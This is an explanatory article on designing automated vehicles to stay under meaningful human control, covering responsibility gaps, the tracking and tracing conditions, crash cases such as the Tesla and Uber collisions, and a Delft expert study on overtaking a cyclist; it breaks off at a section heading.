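# Designing automated vehicles to follow human moral reasons and keep people able to control them

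## Control and responsibility when a car drives itself

An automated vehicle is a road vehicle whose software takes over some or all of the steering, braking and watching of the road from the driver. People still design, sell, license and ride in it, and when it hurts someone, the victims and the courts expect those people to answer for the harm. Meaningful human control is the requirement that people, not software, remain ultimately in control of such a system and morally responsible for it, even when nobody operates it directly. Philosophers, psychologists and traffic engineers at Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands have done much of the work of making this requirement usable for designers.

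A crash in the Florida Keys illustrates the difficulty. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on, which steers and holds the car's speed but requires the driver to keep watching the road. McGee bent down to pick up his phone, and the car ran a red light and a stop sign at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The collision killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible and set damages at about $243 million, $200 million of it punitive, according to a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026).

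Both sides have since argued before an appeals court. Tesla argues that the driver's recklessness caused the collision, not a defect in the car (reported in Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*). The victims' side answers that the driver had a misleading picture of how safe Autopilot was, and that defects did contribute (reported in Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). A manufacturers' association objects in a brief that the verdict punishes carmakers for failing to prevent reckless driving (reported in Kang, 2026, *Biz Group Urges 11th Circ. To Toss $243M Tesla Crash Verdict*).

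It is hard to say who controlled the car. McGee could have braked but did not. The software was steering, but software cannot owe anyone an explanation. Tesla's engineers had decided in advance what the car would react to, and they were not at the junction.

### What the levels ask of the human

People usually describe how a car and its driver divide the work using J3016, a standard from the engineering standards body SAE International. It grades driving automation from level 0 to level 5, and the levels are easiest to understand by what the person in the driver's seat still has to do.

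| SAE level | What the vehicle does | What the human must do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gives warnings or momentary help | Drive |
| 1 | Steers, or controls speed | Do the rest of the driving and supervise constantly |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Supervise constantly and intervene as needed |
| 3 | Drives itself in the conditions it was built for | Resume driving when the vehicle asks |
| 4 | Drives itself in those conditions and copes alone if it cannot continue | Nothing, as long as the conditions hold |
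| 5 | Drives itself wherever a person could | Nothing |

Santoni de Sio, Mecacci and colleagues (2022) explain in *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* that the person counts as driving up to level 2, but not from level 3 upwards. Autopilot is a level 2 system, so in SAE's terms McGee was driving the whole time, including while he was reaching for his phone.

The conditions an automated driving system is designed for, such as roads, speeds and weather, are called its operational design domain (ODD). A driverless shuttle that runs only around one campus, in daylight and at walking pace, has a very narrow ODD but is still level 4. You therefore can't tell much about how capable a car is from its level alone.

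A car's automation level also doesn't show whether people can do the job required of them at that level. A level 2 driver has to monitor a machine that mostly works well, possibly for long stretches, and people are notably poor at this. When drivers can't do the job, they may end up in what the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish called the "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of an impact, a person in the moral crumple zone absorbs the blame, and perhaps the legal liability, for something they had no ability to control. It is doubtful that McGee belongs there, since he chose to take his eyes off the road, but how bad that choice was depends partly on what he had reason to believe about the car.

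### Responsibility gaps

In the moral crumple zone, the wrong person is blamed, but Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, worried about cases where no one can be blamed. He began from the widely accepted principle that people are responsible for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and could choose how to act on them. With ordinary machines, the operating manual passes this control from maker to user by explaining what the machine will do. A user who then switches it on can predict the results and accepts responsibility for them. For example, you are responsible if you burn your house down with a candle, but the maker is responsible if the candle explodes.

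In one hypothetical case, a technician on Earth steers a vehicle on Mars. Radio signals take 20 minutes to arrive, there is a sandstorm, and the vehicle falls into a hole. Nobody is at fault, and society absorbs the loss. In a second case, the vehicle steers itself and learns. It stores pictures of the ground it has crossed, records how difficult each stretch was to cross, and avoids ground that looks like the difficult stretches. It also falls into a hole. The operator gave no command, and the programmer can reply that the algorithm was sound and that the decision rested on data the machine gathered after it landed. The machine made the decision, and neither person had enough control to be responsible.

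A responsibility gap arises when a system causes harm and no person can properly be held responsible for it. Matthias thought this would happen with any machine that keeps learning while in use, because learning by trial and error involves making errors. Good average performance doesn't close the gap, because it doesn't guarantee how the machine will behave in a particular case. Society could either give up such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or face the gap.

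The Florida crash is puzzling even without machine learning. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) addresses roughly this kind of puzzle. Large organisations created the same trouble, known as "the problem of many hands", long before AI. A modern car involves even more parties. One company builds it, another supplies the software, a third supplies the machine learning, and other people's driving provides the data. A standards agency, a traffic authority and a licensing body also play a part. After a crash, each of them may be able to say honestly that they could not have foreseen it.

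Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also think that "responsibility" covers four different things, and that each can go missing separately.

- Culpability is blame for wrongdoing, and it requires intention, knowledge or control. The gap opens when a crash was avoidable but no individual could have predicted or prevented it. This is the gap that Matthias described.
- Moral accountability is the everyday duty to give your reasons when someone asks for them. A doctor who relies on an opaque diagnostic program cannot explain the diagnosis to the patient. Engineers can be in the same position with one another, if none of them can say what the whole project is for.
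- Public accountability is the duty of officials to explain themselves to a forum that can question and judge them. It weakens when a public body's decisions depend on software from private contractors who will not, or cannot, disclose how it works.
- Active responsibility looks forward, to preventing harm and doing some good. It fails when the people who build or use a system don't realise that this duty is theirs, or do realise it and lack the skill or the motivation.

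The four affect each other. If everyone in the chain has a good excuse, everyone has less reason to take care.

Some philosophers think these concerns are exaggerated. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller (2016), whose argument Santoni de Sio and Mecacci consider the most careful of its kind, point out that bridges and buildings sometimes collapse without anyone being to blame, and that we accept this if the builders took reasonable precautions. They argue that we should treat intelligent machines the same way, by reducing the total risk, keeping the risk to each individual as small as possible, and making the failure rate as low as is technologically feasible. Some accidents will then be nobody's fault, which they do not consider a moral problem.

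Santoni de Sio and Mecacci concede that some culpability gaps are unavoidable and acceptable, but they doubt that anyone yet knows how to tell which ones. Engineers agree on what reasonable care means for a bridge, but not for a system whose behaviour emerges from training and from the work of many contributors. The standard "as low as technologically feasible" also lets experts set the threshold, and they may sincerely believe that they did all anyone could ask. Courts have grown wary of this in medical negligence cases, where they no longer rely only on the profession's own opinion. This seems a good reply on who sets the standard. The further complaint, that Simpson and Müller ignore accountability and active responsibility, will persuade only someone who already accepts the broader list that includes them.

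Another doubt about responsibility gaps is that harm from AI usually has too many responsible people rather than too few. The Florida jury did assign Tesla a share of the blame, but only after someone had died. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci note that liability law requires provable harm, so it misses risky conduct that happens to hurt nobody, and that a rich company can simply pay. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) argues that the current concept is defective and proposes splitting it into "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments". Judging by the names, problems with what people know and problems with what they control may need separate fixes.

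### Meaningful human control

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate over autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention. Article 36, a campaigning organisation, proposed the principle that humans, not computers, should ultimately remain in control of decisions about lethal force, and so be morally responsible for them. Scholars and governments quickly adopted the phrase, probably in part because nobody had defined it precisely.

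Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) try to define meaningful human control in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They first argue that having a human "in the loop" is not enough. A soldier who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on is in the loop but controls very little that matters. Someone may also have real causal power over a system without properly understanding what it can do. Appointing a responsible person doesn't help, because criminal law usually requires knowledge, intention and opportunity, and a court may find that the person had none of them.

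They took a better notion of control from the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who in 1998 asked what makes a person responsible for an ordinary action. Their answer was "guidance control", which requires that the process in the person that leads to the action respond to reasons and be the person's own. An agoraphobic who knows they should help someone in trouble outside but cannot leave the house doesn't meet the first condition, because the process fails to respond to a strong reason. A victim of brainwashing may respond to reasons well but doesn't meet the second, because the reasons are someone else's. By contrast, a person who decides an important matter by tossing a coin has adopted that method as their own and is still responsible for the decision.

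This account doesn't require free will that is exempt from ordinary causes. If responsibility depended on a special human power of decision, it would disappear whenever someone delegated a decision to a device. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven instead treat the device as part of the process through which people act. The driver, software, car and road together fill the role of the mind in Fischer and Ravizza's theory, so the theory's requirements for the mind become requirements for the design.

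Responsiveness to reasons becomes *tracking*: the system's behaviour has to change with the relevant reasons of the relevant people. The word comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. For Nozick, you know that P only if two conditionals hold in addition to P being true and your believing it:

- if P were false, you would not believe P;
- if P were true, you would believe P.

Both are about what would happen in other circumstances, so a good record to date is limited evidence. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of an image classifier that told wolves from huskies without a mistake. Someone then found that it was detecting snow in the background, so it would have labelled a husky in snow a wolf. A car would have the same defect if it stopped for every pedestrian in testing only because they were all on painted crossings. Tracking also requires the car both to register the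 facts (a child is in the road) and to act as people's reasons require. The definition doesn't demand perfect reliability, and systems that work with probabilities can qualify, but someone has to set a reasonable threshold.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven turn ownership into a requirement they call *tracing*. Philosophers already used this word for cases like the drunk driver, who is in no state to be responsible at the moment of the crash but was responsible earlier, when choosing to drink. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the idea to systems involving many people. At least one person involved in designing or using the system must understand, or be in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects it may have. That same person must also be able to see that others may legitimately react morally to them for what the system does. Tracing is meant to prevent harm as much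 as to assign blame, since such a person has both the means and the motive to step in before harm occurs.

A vehicle can satisfy the tracking condition without satisfying the tracing condition. Suppose a car with a manual and an automated mode keeps to the rules, gives cyclists room and goes where its owner wants. Tracking holds, at least in the situations the car has met so far. Tracing can still fail, as Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019) describe in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*. The manufacturer knows the system's limits but shifts responsibility to the buyer through the terms and conditions. The buyer accepts responsibility but badly overestimates the car or their own ability to take the wheel back in time. Neither party both understands the system's limits and feels answerable for what it does. If the victims' account of the Florida crash is right, something like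 this happened there.

The reverse case is a car company manager who puts a vehicle on public roads knowing that nobody can sufficiently predict or explain its behaviour. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that opaque software does not excuse the manager, who chose to release it. Tracing holds, provided the manager also understands that they will be to blame, but tracking fails because the car may brake for a plastic bag and not for a pedestrian.

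Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss a commander who knowingly uses a weapon that cannot comply with the laws of war in order to gain an advantage, and succeeds. They count tracking as satisfied because the weapon responds to her reasons, even though those reasons are bad. The manager could perhaps make the same argument if the plan was to reach the market first and the car served that plan. Whether the argument works depends on which reasons count as relevant. The car fails the tracking condition if pedestrian safety is one of them, but it may pass if only the company's goals count. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a system can be under meaningful human control and still pursue bad ends. They regard control as necessary but not sufficient for a good system.

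### Controllers who never touch the wheel

Under the road traffic conventions of Geneva (1949) and Vienna (1968), control means an operator's ability to steer the vehicle directly. Tracking does not require direct steering. If a council lowers the speed limit on a street and the cars there slow down, the councillors' reasons have changed what the cars do, even though no councillor has operated one. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio make this point about infrastructure and traffic norms in general, since signs and signals carry the intentions of the people who planned them. Designers, regulators and even society at large can therefore count as controllers.

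Control can also improve without any change to the car. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine a vehicle that cannot deal safely with pedestrians and cyclists. If it has separate lanes and never meets any, it may arguably remain under meaningful human control. The road authority has then matched the road to the car's operational design domain (ODD). The software also doesn't have to include every reason, because the condition of responding to reasons applies to people and machines together, and a human may be the one who responds.

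Santoni de Sio and Mecacci apply the idea to the 2018 Uber crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which a test car in automated mode killed a pedestrian after its sensing system failed. An operator was on board and could have intervened, so the law treated her as the person in control, and prosecutors charged her. They argue that this is too simple. Uber had decided to try out features that were not yet safe on public roads, and Arizona's authorities had accommodated the tests to attract technology companies. Both therefore bear some culpability, at least at first sight, and both owe the victim's relatives and the public an explanation. The argument is persuasive about Tempe, but a longer list of controllers may give each of them more people to blame, which is the problem of many hands again. Tracing offers some protection because it involves establishing what each person actually knew and was able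 to do.

According to Santoni de Sio and colleagues, the theory deliberately leaves open who the relevant people are and which of their reasons count. They add that the people whose reasons the car tracks need not be the ones who satisfy tracing. For cars, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven partly answer the question of which reasons count by including all the official traffic rules and some of the unwritten conventions, but possibly not an individual driver's private version of them. This doesn't settle what the car should do when the traffic around it is moving faster than the speed limit. Later tools from Delft help people organise such judgements, but people still have to make them. These tools include a "proximity scale", which orders reasons by how closely they bear on a particular action, and a scorecard for tracing.

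How much control is enough is also unsettled. In 2018 tracking and tracing were described as necessary conditions, which suggests that a system either meets them or doesn't. A year later Mecacci and Santoni de Sio preferred to call them criteria, which a system can satisfy to different degrees. This is more realistic for engineers, who can then compare two designs and choose the better one, but it doesn't give regulators a threshold for deciding when a car is fit for public roads.

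## Whose reasons the vehicle should follow

The tracking condition doesn't settle whose reasons a vehicle should follow, or which of their reasons. Suppose an automated car comes up behind a cyclist where a solid double line forbids crossing into the other lane. The passenger is late for a meeting, the cyclist wants a safe distance, and the road authority wants everyone to keep to their own lane. The car can stay behind the cyclist, squeeze past inside its lane, or cross the line, and each option goes against what one of them wants.

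### Michon's three levels of driving

Traffic psychology already had an account of what a driver controls. In 1985 John Michon divided driving into three tasks:

- Strategic planning covers the trip as a whole, such as where to go and by which route.
- Tactical manoeuvring covers overtaking, turning and giving way.
- Operational control covers steering, braking and accelerating from moment to moment.

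The higher tasks constrain the lower ones. A decision to drive home largely determines which exit to take, and the exit determines when to turn the wheel.

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio define control as the extent to which a vehicle responds to a person's plans, manoeuvres or operations. The person loses control only when the vehicle responds to none of them. This definition suits partly automated cars, because the software can take over manoeuvres and operations while leaving the plans to the driver.

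Mecacci and Santoni de Sio also think the definition is too easy to satisfy. Someone who types in an address and then depends on software they don't understand still counts as being in control, as long as the car heads for that address, and this makes for unsafe cars. The definition also treats people and machines alike. Software that steers counts as having operational control even though it cannot answer for a crash, which creates responsibility gaps. Michon was describing what drivers do, and Mecacci and Santoni de Sio admit it is unclear how far his levels amount to a general theory of control. Their criticism applies to anyone who uses the levels to decide whether a person is in charge of an automated car.

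### The proximity scale

Michon's levels go no further than the driver's own plans. To include other people's reasons, Mecacci and Santoni de Sio turned to the philosophy of action, which studies how reasons explain what people do.

Elizabeth Anscombe distinguished three kinds of intention in her book *Intention* (1957). You can open a door intentionally, enter a flat with the intention of stealing, or intend to go to the cinema tonight without having done anything yet. Intentions can therefore be closer to an action or further from it. Anscombe also thought that we need the concept of intention mainly to make sense of behaviour, and that physical explanations are better for finding its causes. On this view, we can make sense of what a car does by referring to a person's reasons, even if that person never touched the car.

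Michael Bratman added that an intention about the future is usually part of a larger plan, which people tend not to reconsider and which rules out conflicting intentions. If you plan to drive home after dinner, you have to refuse the wine. Philosophers call intentions about the present "proximal" and intentions about later "distal". Joseph Raz argued that rules and norms are reasons too, because they organise people's plans much as plans organise their actions.

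The proximity scale puts all of these in one order, according to how closely they bear on what the vehicle does. Two things determine a reason's place:

- Time matters because a proximal reason usually comes shortly before the action. Only the order counts, so a delay changes nothing. A person on Earth who steers a vehicle on Mars away from a crater has a very proximal reason, even if the signal takes 14 minutes to arrive.
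- Complexity matters because a distal reason usually contains many simpler ones and affects behaviour only through them. The plan to go home works through particular turns and changes of speed.

For a car that steers right to leave a motorway, the order might look like this.

| Place on the scale | Reason | Typical holder | Michon's level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most distal | Road users should not endanger one another | Society | None |
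| | Vehicles must signal before changing lane | Lawmakers | None |
| | This model should change lanes early and smoothly | Designers | None |
| | Get home safely | Driver | Strategic |
| | Take this exit | Driver | Tactical |
| Most proximal | Steer right now | Driver | Operational |

The scale is continuous, and the rows divide it only for convenience. Designers are the hardest to place. Their choices apply to every trip in every car of a model, so these choices are more general than one driver's plan, and the law constrains them in turn. But designers also decide how hard the car brakes, which is about as proximal as a decision can be.

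People can have a distal reason without having any of the proximal reasons involved in acting on it. For example, a train passenger may plan to be in the city by noon but have no view about when the train should brake. An automated car can likewise track its passenger's plan even if the passenger has no view about when the car should brake.

### A car that obeys its driver and still fails

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio developed the scale for "dual-mode" vehicles, which a person or the software can drive. When such a car steers right, the driver may intend to leave the motorway, to go home, to get to bed early and to do well at work the next day. All of these intentions explain the same movement, so whether the car follows its driver's reasons can depend on which point on the scale is considered.

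They apply this to a fatal crash in 2016. The sensors of a Tesla Model S on Autopilot failed to recognise a lorry crossing the road, and the car hit it, killing its own driver. Tesla argued that the car had behaved according to its limited capabilities, and that the driver had ignored several warnings and was not monitoring it. If only the most proximal reasons count, the car passes the tracking test, because it would have stopped if the driver had braked in time.

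Mecacci and Santoni de Sio argue that the car failed to respond to the driver's more distal reasons. He wanted to hand over the driving, and he also wanted to arrive safely. The car could not detect that the first had come to threaten the second. It did not detect the lorry. Earlier, it had also failed to register that the driver was in no position to intervene, so it did not slow down and stop in the emergency lane when he failed to respond. They call this a control gap. The driver had stopped carrying out his general intention, and nobody had designed the car to carry it out for him. Adding automation can therefore sometimes give people more control, provided it responds to the right reasons.

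They then sketch a policy that a car could follow:

1. Respond to a proximal reason if and only if it does not conflict with a more distal one.
2. Respond to the most proximal reason that the first rule allows.

In one hypothetical case, Lucy prefers to drive herself home through thick fog, and her car lets her. When a wreck appears in her lane, the car swerves around it, because her intention to keep going straight conflicts with her plan to get home safely. In another, John sees the same wreck while riding on autopilot and wants to drive on. His car disables the pedals and steering wheel, pulls over, calls the emergency services and tells him to go and help. The car puts the legal duty to rescue first because that duty is more distal than anything John wants.

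Most people would be glad to have Lucy's car, but John's is harder to like. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio say they are not advocating cars like his, and that other policies could give drivers more freedom. The first rule is also a problem because it ranks reasons by their distance from the action, which is a poor guide to their importance. The ban on crossing a solid line is more distal than a driver's intention to swerve around a child, yet nobody wants the ban to take priority. One could reply that the duty not to hurt people is more distal still, but that requires ranking two norms against each other, and neither time nor complexity helps much with that.

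A more practical worry is that a car would need to understand language and society to recognise such conflicts. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio answer that the people in the system can supply that understanding.

### Reasons people have and good reasons

Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, objects that the intentions and plans on the scale are not, strictly speaking, reasons, because they are states of mind. He distinguishes motivating reasons (the beliefs and desires that move someone to act) from normative reasons (facts that count in favour of acting). For example, Alida takes an umbrella to work because she thinks it will rain and doesn't want to get wet. If it isn't going to rain, she has a motivating reason to take it but no normative one.

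The difference matters more in traffic. Suppose a driver wants to change lanes and believes the next lane is empty, but a motorcycle is alongside. A car that tracks the driver's motivating reason changes lanes, whereas one that tracks the normative reasons stays in its lane.

This distinction is separate from the one between proximal and distal reasons. A driver can be wrong about whether to steer right, or about whether doing so will help their career. The same must be true at society's end of the scale. If everyone in a town ignores the rules at a certain roundabout, their habit is a widely shared norm, but it may still be a bad reason for a car to do the same.

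Veluwenkamp argues for normative reasons by appealing to Fischer and Ravizza's theory, on which tracking is based. Such theories are meant partly to explain why a person with an irresistible addiction is not in control of what they do. The addict constantly acts on motivating reasons, since they want the drug and believe it will bring a high, but they can't respond to the good reasons for stopping. If responding to motivating reasons were enough for control, the addict would be in control. A theory of vehicle control that depends on this account for its plausibility must therefore also be about normative reasons.

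This seems right, and it explains Lucy's case better than the original does. Her car should swerve because there is a wreck in the lane, which is a reason to swerve whatever her plans are. Some philosophers hold that a person's normative reasons depend on that person's motivations. But Veluwenkamp points out that many of them mean the motivations people would have under ideal conditions, so a car that followed people's actual motivations would still go wrong.

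However, a car cannot look up the good reasons, so engineers have to build in what somebody believes them to be, and that person may be mistaken too. The distinction still gives engineers a reason to check a driver's wish against the facts before the car acts on it.

### Whose control it is if the reasons belong to everyone

Having corrected the theory, Veluwenkamp finds a new problem in the result. Some reasons are tied to a particular person. If you should visit your mother because she is your mother, the reason is yours and not a stranger's. Philosophers call such reasons agent-relative. If you should visit her only because it would make the world happier, then anyone who could produce the same happiness has just as strong a reason, and the reason is agent-neutral. Classical utilitarianism holds that all moral reasons are agent-neutral. His argument runs as follows:

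1. Meaningful human control should tell us who is responsible when a system causes harm.
2. The tracking condition plays an important part in telling us.
3. If all reasons are agent-neutral, the tracking condition cannot play that part.
4. So meaningful human control is incompatible with any theory on which all reasons are agent-neutral.

He supports the first premise by pointing out that people wanted meaningful human control to close responsibility gaps. Closing these gaps requires that somebody be responsible and that others can find out who. A weapon that always minimised casualties would have a worthy aim, but people still would not know whom to hold responsible for an unjust death. For the second premise, he relies on supporters of the theory such as Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, who say that identifying whose reasons a system follows helps to determine who controls it.

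The argument depends mostly on the third premise. Suppose a car slows down for a cyclist. If the cyclist's safety is an agent-neutral reason, it is a reason for the passenger, the designer, the road authority and everyone else. The car then tracks all their reasons equally, so we can't use tracking to single out any one of them. Motivating reasons would avoid this problem because they are states of mind, which always belong to a particular person.

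Veluwenkamp sees three possible responses to this problem. Supporters could deny that reasons are agent-neutral, but this would commit a design method to one side of an old dispute in ethics. They could return to motivating reasons, but they would lose the support of the theories of individual responsibility. Or they could assign responsibility through tracing instead of tracking, which he prefers. Tracking would then be used only to judge whether the vehicle behaves as good reasons require.

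His preferred option fits well with the Delft theory's existing view that the people whose reasons a car tracks need not be the people who satisfy tracing. A drawback is that councillors who lower a speed limit would no longer count as responsible controllers merely because the cars slow down. Someone would also have to show that the councillors understood the cars and their own responsibility for what the cars do.

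Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) offer another reply in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*. Their argument is about software agents that do office work, but it also applies to vehicles. In their example, an agent handles correspondence for the head of a research group. Her duty of confidentiality may ultimately rest on reasons that anyone has, but she has it as a member of her institution, just as she has a duty to make time for students as their supervisor. The agent tracks the reasons that come with her roles, so it is clear whose reasons they are. Baum and colleagues accept that this limits the theory to cases where somebody has such a role.

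Car makers, road authorities and licensed drivers all have roles that carry duties, so the reply may work quite well for road traffic. Cyclists are harder to fit in because they have not delegated anything to the car. On this account, their safety seems to count only because someone else has a duty to protect them. That may be enough to assign responsibility, but it gives cyclists no say in what the duty requires.

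The same example shows how a system can follow immediate wishes but fail wider norms. The agent declines each meeting for a good reason, such as the slot being taken or the topic being minor. Over a week, though, most of the refusals go to students, because they tend to ask at short notice. The head of the group would reject this pattern if she saw it, but no single refusal reveals it. A car could likewise brake, merge and give way correctly every time and still, as Baum and colleagues put it, fail to track the driver's plan to get home safely rather than quickly. Patterns across many cars are harder still to address, and doing so means coordinating whole streams of traffic.

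### Asking experts which reasons count

Designers still have to decide which reasons to build in. Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025), in *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, put this question to 18 specialists in automated vehicles. Most earlier research had looked at unavoidable crashes, where the only choice is whom to hit. The Delft group studied ordinary driving, where the stakes are lower and conflicts are much more common.

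The researchers found their first candidates through their professional networks and then asked those people to suggest others. Of the 35 people they contacted, 18 agreed to take part, 12 from universities and six from industry. Their fields included motion planning, human factors, ethics and law. According to the paper, the participants came from seven countries, but its list of participants includes only four: seven people from the Netherlands, six from the United States, four from the United Kingdom and one from Israel.

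Each online interview was to last 45 to 60 minutes. It began with open questions about what an automated vehicle should consider when planning a manoeuvre, and which moral aspects matter. The researchers split the answers into separate statements. They distinguished the behaviour each statement recommended, such as slowing down near pedestrians, from the reason for it, such as protecting people who are easily hurt. They then noted whose reason it was and assigned it to one or more of four layers: moral norms and Michon's three levels.

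In the journal version, *Reasons and principles for automated vehicle decisions in ethically ambiguous everyday scenarios*, Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2026) report how well the coders agreed when they assigned the layers independently. They used Cohen's kappa, on which 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means the agreement expected by chance.

| Layer | Agreement between coders (kappa) |
|---|---|
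| Moral | 0.77 for one pair |
| Tactical | 0.62 for one pair |
| Strategic | 0.11 to 0.22 |
| Operational | 0.00 to 0.18 |

The coders later discussed their differences until they agreed on everything, but this doesn't show that another team would arrive at the same final list. Kappa also tends to be low for rare categories, which may partly explain the operational result. Even so, people who knew the proximity scale well could hardly agree on which reasons were strategic, and a car's designers would have to make the same judgement.

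The interviews produced thirteen categories of reason, which fall roughly into five groups:

- rules and manners: obeying traffic law, behaving in ways others find appropriate, and adapting to local customs;
- the wider public: fairness, environmental impact, and acceptance by users and the public;
- other people on the road: reducing risk, and communicating and cooperating with them;
- the trip: efficiency and comfort;
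- the automation itself: constant monitoring of the road, timely warnings before the driver must take over, and not relying on a driver to stay alert.

No new category appeared after the 14th interview, which suggests that the list is fairly complete for experts like those interviewed. But this is little evidence of how widely such experts share each reason. In the preprint, five of the thirteen categories came from only one expert each, at least in the answers to the opening questions.

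One expert pointed out that a car aiming for zero risk might never move. Another worried that special lanes for automated cars would shut out people who can't afford one. A third thought a car should keep up with the surrounding traffic, even above the speed limit, if driving slower would be more dangerous. The same expert wanted cars to obey the law at roundabouts where local drivers don't. These two views are consistent if a car should break the law only when doing so is safer.

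Suryana and colleagues say they mean normative reasons in Veluwenkamp's sense. An interview can collect only experts' opinions about which reasons are good, though these are more useful than a record of what drivers happen to want.

### Overtaking the cyclist

The experts then watched a video of the cyclist problem. The passenger has an important meeting and will arrive in 20 minutes if the car keeps its speed. The cyclist is travelling at half the car's speed. Solid double yellow lines forbid crossing, and there is no safe passing zone in sight, but the opposite lane is empty at that moment.

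The researchers asked what everyone on the road would do next, and why. Many experts answered, and some also volunteered what the car should do.

Those who predicted that the car would stay behind mainly reasoned that makers program cars to obey the law and that staying back is safer. Several of those who predicted overtaking thought the driver would become impatient, take the wheel and cross the line. One expert predicted that the car itself would pass because British law allows drivers to overtake a cyclist travelling below 10 mph. These people disagreed partly because they were imagining different laws and cars.

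Just one expert, the only specialist in automated vehicle law, said the car should stay behind the cyclist. At least six said it should overtake, even if that meant crossing the line. They argued that a car driving slowly behind a bicycle holds up traffic, which creates its own risks, and that being followed closely is stressful for the cyclist. They also mentioned frustrated passengers, extra emissions and the driver's workload. Safety was a reason on both sides, against attempting a risky manoeuvre and against obstructing the road.

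The two-rule policy of Mecacci and Santoni de Sio would probably have kept the car behind the bicycle, since a traffic law is more distal than a passenger's wish to be on time. Most of the experts who said what the car should do reasoned differently, asking what the line was for and whether keeping to it served that purpose here.

Suryana and colleagues derive an order of priorities from these answers. The safety of vulnerable road users, such as cyclists and pedestrians, comes first. Overall traffic safety and obedience to the rules come next, and both are important but conditional. Secondary values such as comfort and efficiency count only when they don't compromise safety. The car should normally obey the law, but it may depart from it when strict obedience would undermine a higher priority.

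How much this permits depends on the version. In the 2025 preprint, a car may favour a pragmatic action if strict obedience gets in the way of comfort, efficiency or environmental quality, as long as safety is fully maintained. That wording might justify crossing the line when the passenger is late and the lane is empty. The journal version ties the exception to higher-priority values. Read strictly, it allows the car to cross only if staying behind would be worse for the cyclist or for traffic safety, so the passenger's meeting is irrelevant. Even the cyclist's stress may not be enough, because the car could relieve it legally by dropping further back. The stricter reading seems better because a regulator could check whether the car had any lawful way to protect the cyclist. An exception for efficiency would be hard to limit, since almost any breach of a traffic rule makes somebody's journey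 more efficient.

The evidence for the order has a weakness under both readings. The preprint states that the questions did not explicitly ask what the car should do, and it draws the priorities from both predictions and recommendations. A prediction that cars will obey the law because their makers program them to does not show that they should. The recommendations are more relevant, but they come only from the experts who chose to offer them.

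### Whether experts can speak for cyclists

Experts have relevant knowledge of what sensors miss, what the law allows and how supervising drivers behave, while a cyclist may know none of this. Some of the 18 experts, particularly the Dutch ones, presumably ride bicycles themselves, but the researchers chose them for their knowledge of automated vehicles. Suryana and colleagues also say that the findings reflect Western views.

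The claim that cyclists dislike having a car behind them illustrates the problem. Experts made it on cyclists' behalf, as one argument for breaking a traffic rule. Later in the interview, the researchers asked the experts to imagine being the cyclist and rate, from 0 to 100, how far the car considered their wish to feel safe. Such ratings can feed into the numerical reason scores used in motion planning, but they are experts' guesses about how a cyclist would judge the car.

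*Safety Assessment of the Interaction Between an Automated Vehicle and a Cyclist*, by Oskina, Farah and colleagues, describes a controlled field test in which a vehicle came up behind 29 cyclists and either followed or overtook them. For safety, a person drove in every scenario, including those that represented an automated car. An experiment like this could test whether being followed really is worse for cyclists than being overtaken, and at what distance, but it couldn't settle whether a car may break the law for their sake.

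Asking the general public would include more people but wouldn't guarantee better reasons. Suryana and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Peng Liu and Jinting Liu, whose participants favoured cars that protect their occupants above all else. That preference conflicts with the experts' first priority, and a cyclist would have good reason to object to it. Veluwenkamp's distinction applies to majorities as well as drivers, since many people can want something they have no good reason to want. The public still has a claim to be heard, because it has to share the road with these vehicles.

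Choosing whom to ask can change what the car does. In another overtaking scenario, *A Framework for Human-Reason-Aligned Trajectory Evaluation in Automated Vehicles* (2025) reports that small changes in the weight given to each person's reasons could switch the car from one manoeuvre to another. Suryana (2026), in *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles*, therefore holds that designers need a way to identify the relevant people. For the road with the double line, those people would have to include a cyclist.

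## Design requirements for vehicles that answer to people

Tracking and tracing are hard to translate directly into a design. An engineering team still has to work out who the relevant people are and how software could recognise a moral reason. It also has to decide whether the car should check that somebody understands it or leave that to training and licensing.

In *Meaningful human control*, Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021) narrow the problem to four properties a system should have. The thirteen researchers, all at Delft, came from engineering, computer science, philosophy, ethnography and design. They started from tracking and tracing, brainstormed ways to achieve them, and grouped the ideas into themes. The properties are therefore expert proposals rather than experimental findings, though other researchers have since tried to measure them in a driving simulator.

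Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues give the example of a car that can normally finish a whole trip without help, which the manufacturer stresses in its advertising. The driver may let go of the wheel but has to supervise constantly and take over when the car displays a message and sounds a loud alarm. The car doesn't monitor the driver. The paper calls this car "conditionally automated", which usually means level 3, but constant supervision is a level 2 duty. A buyer could easily confuse the two levels too.

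### The moral operational design domain

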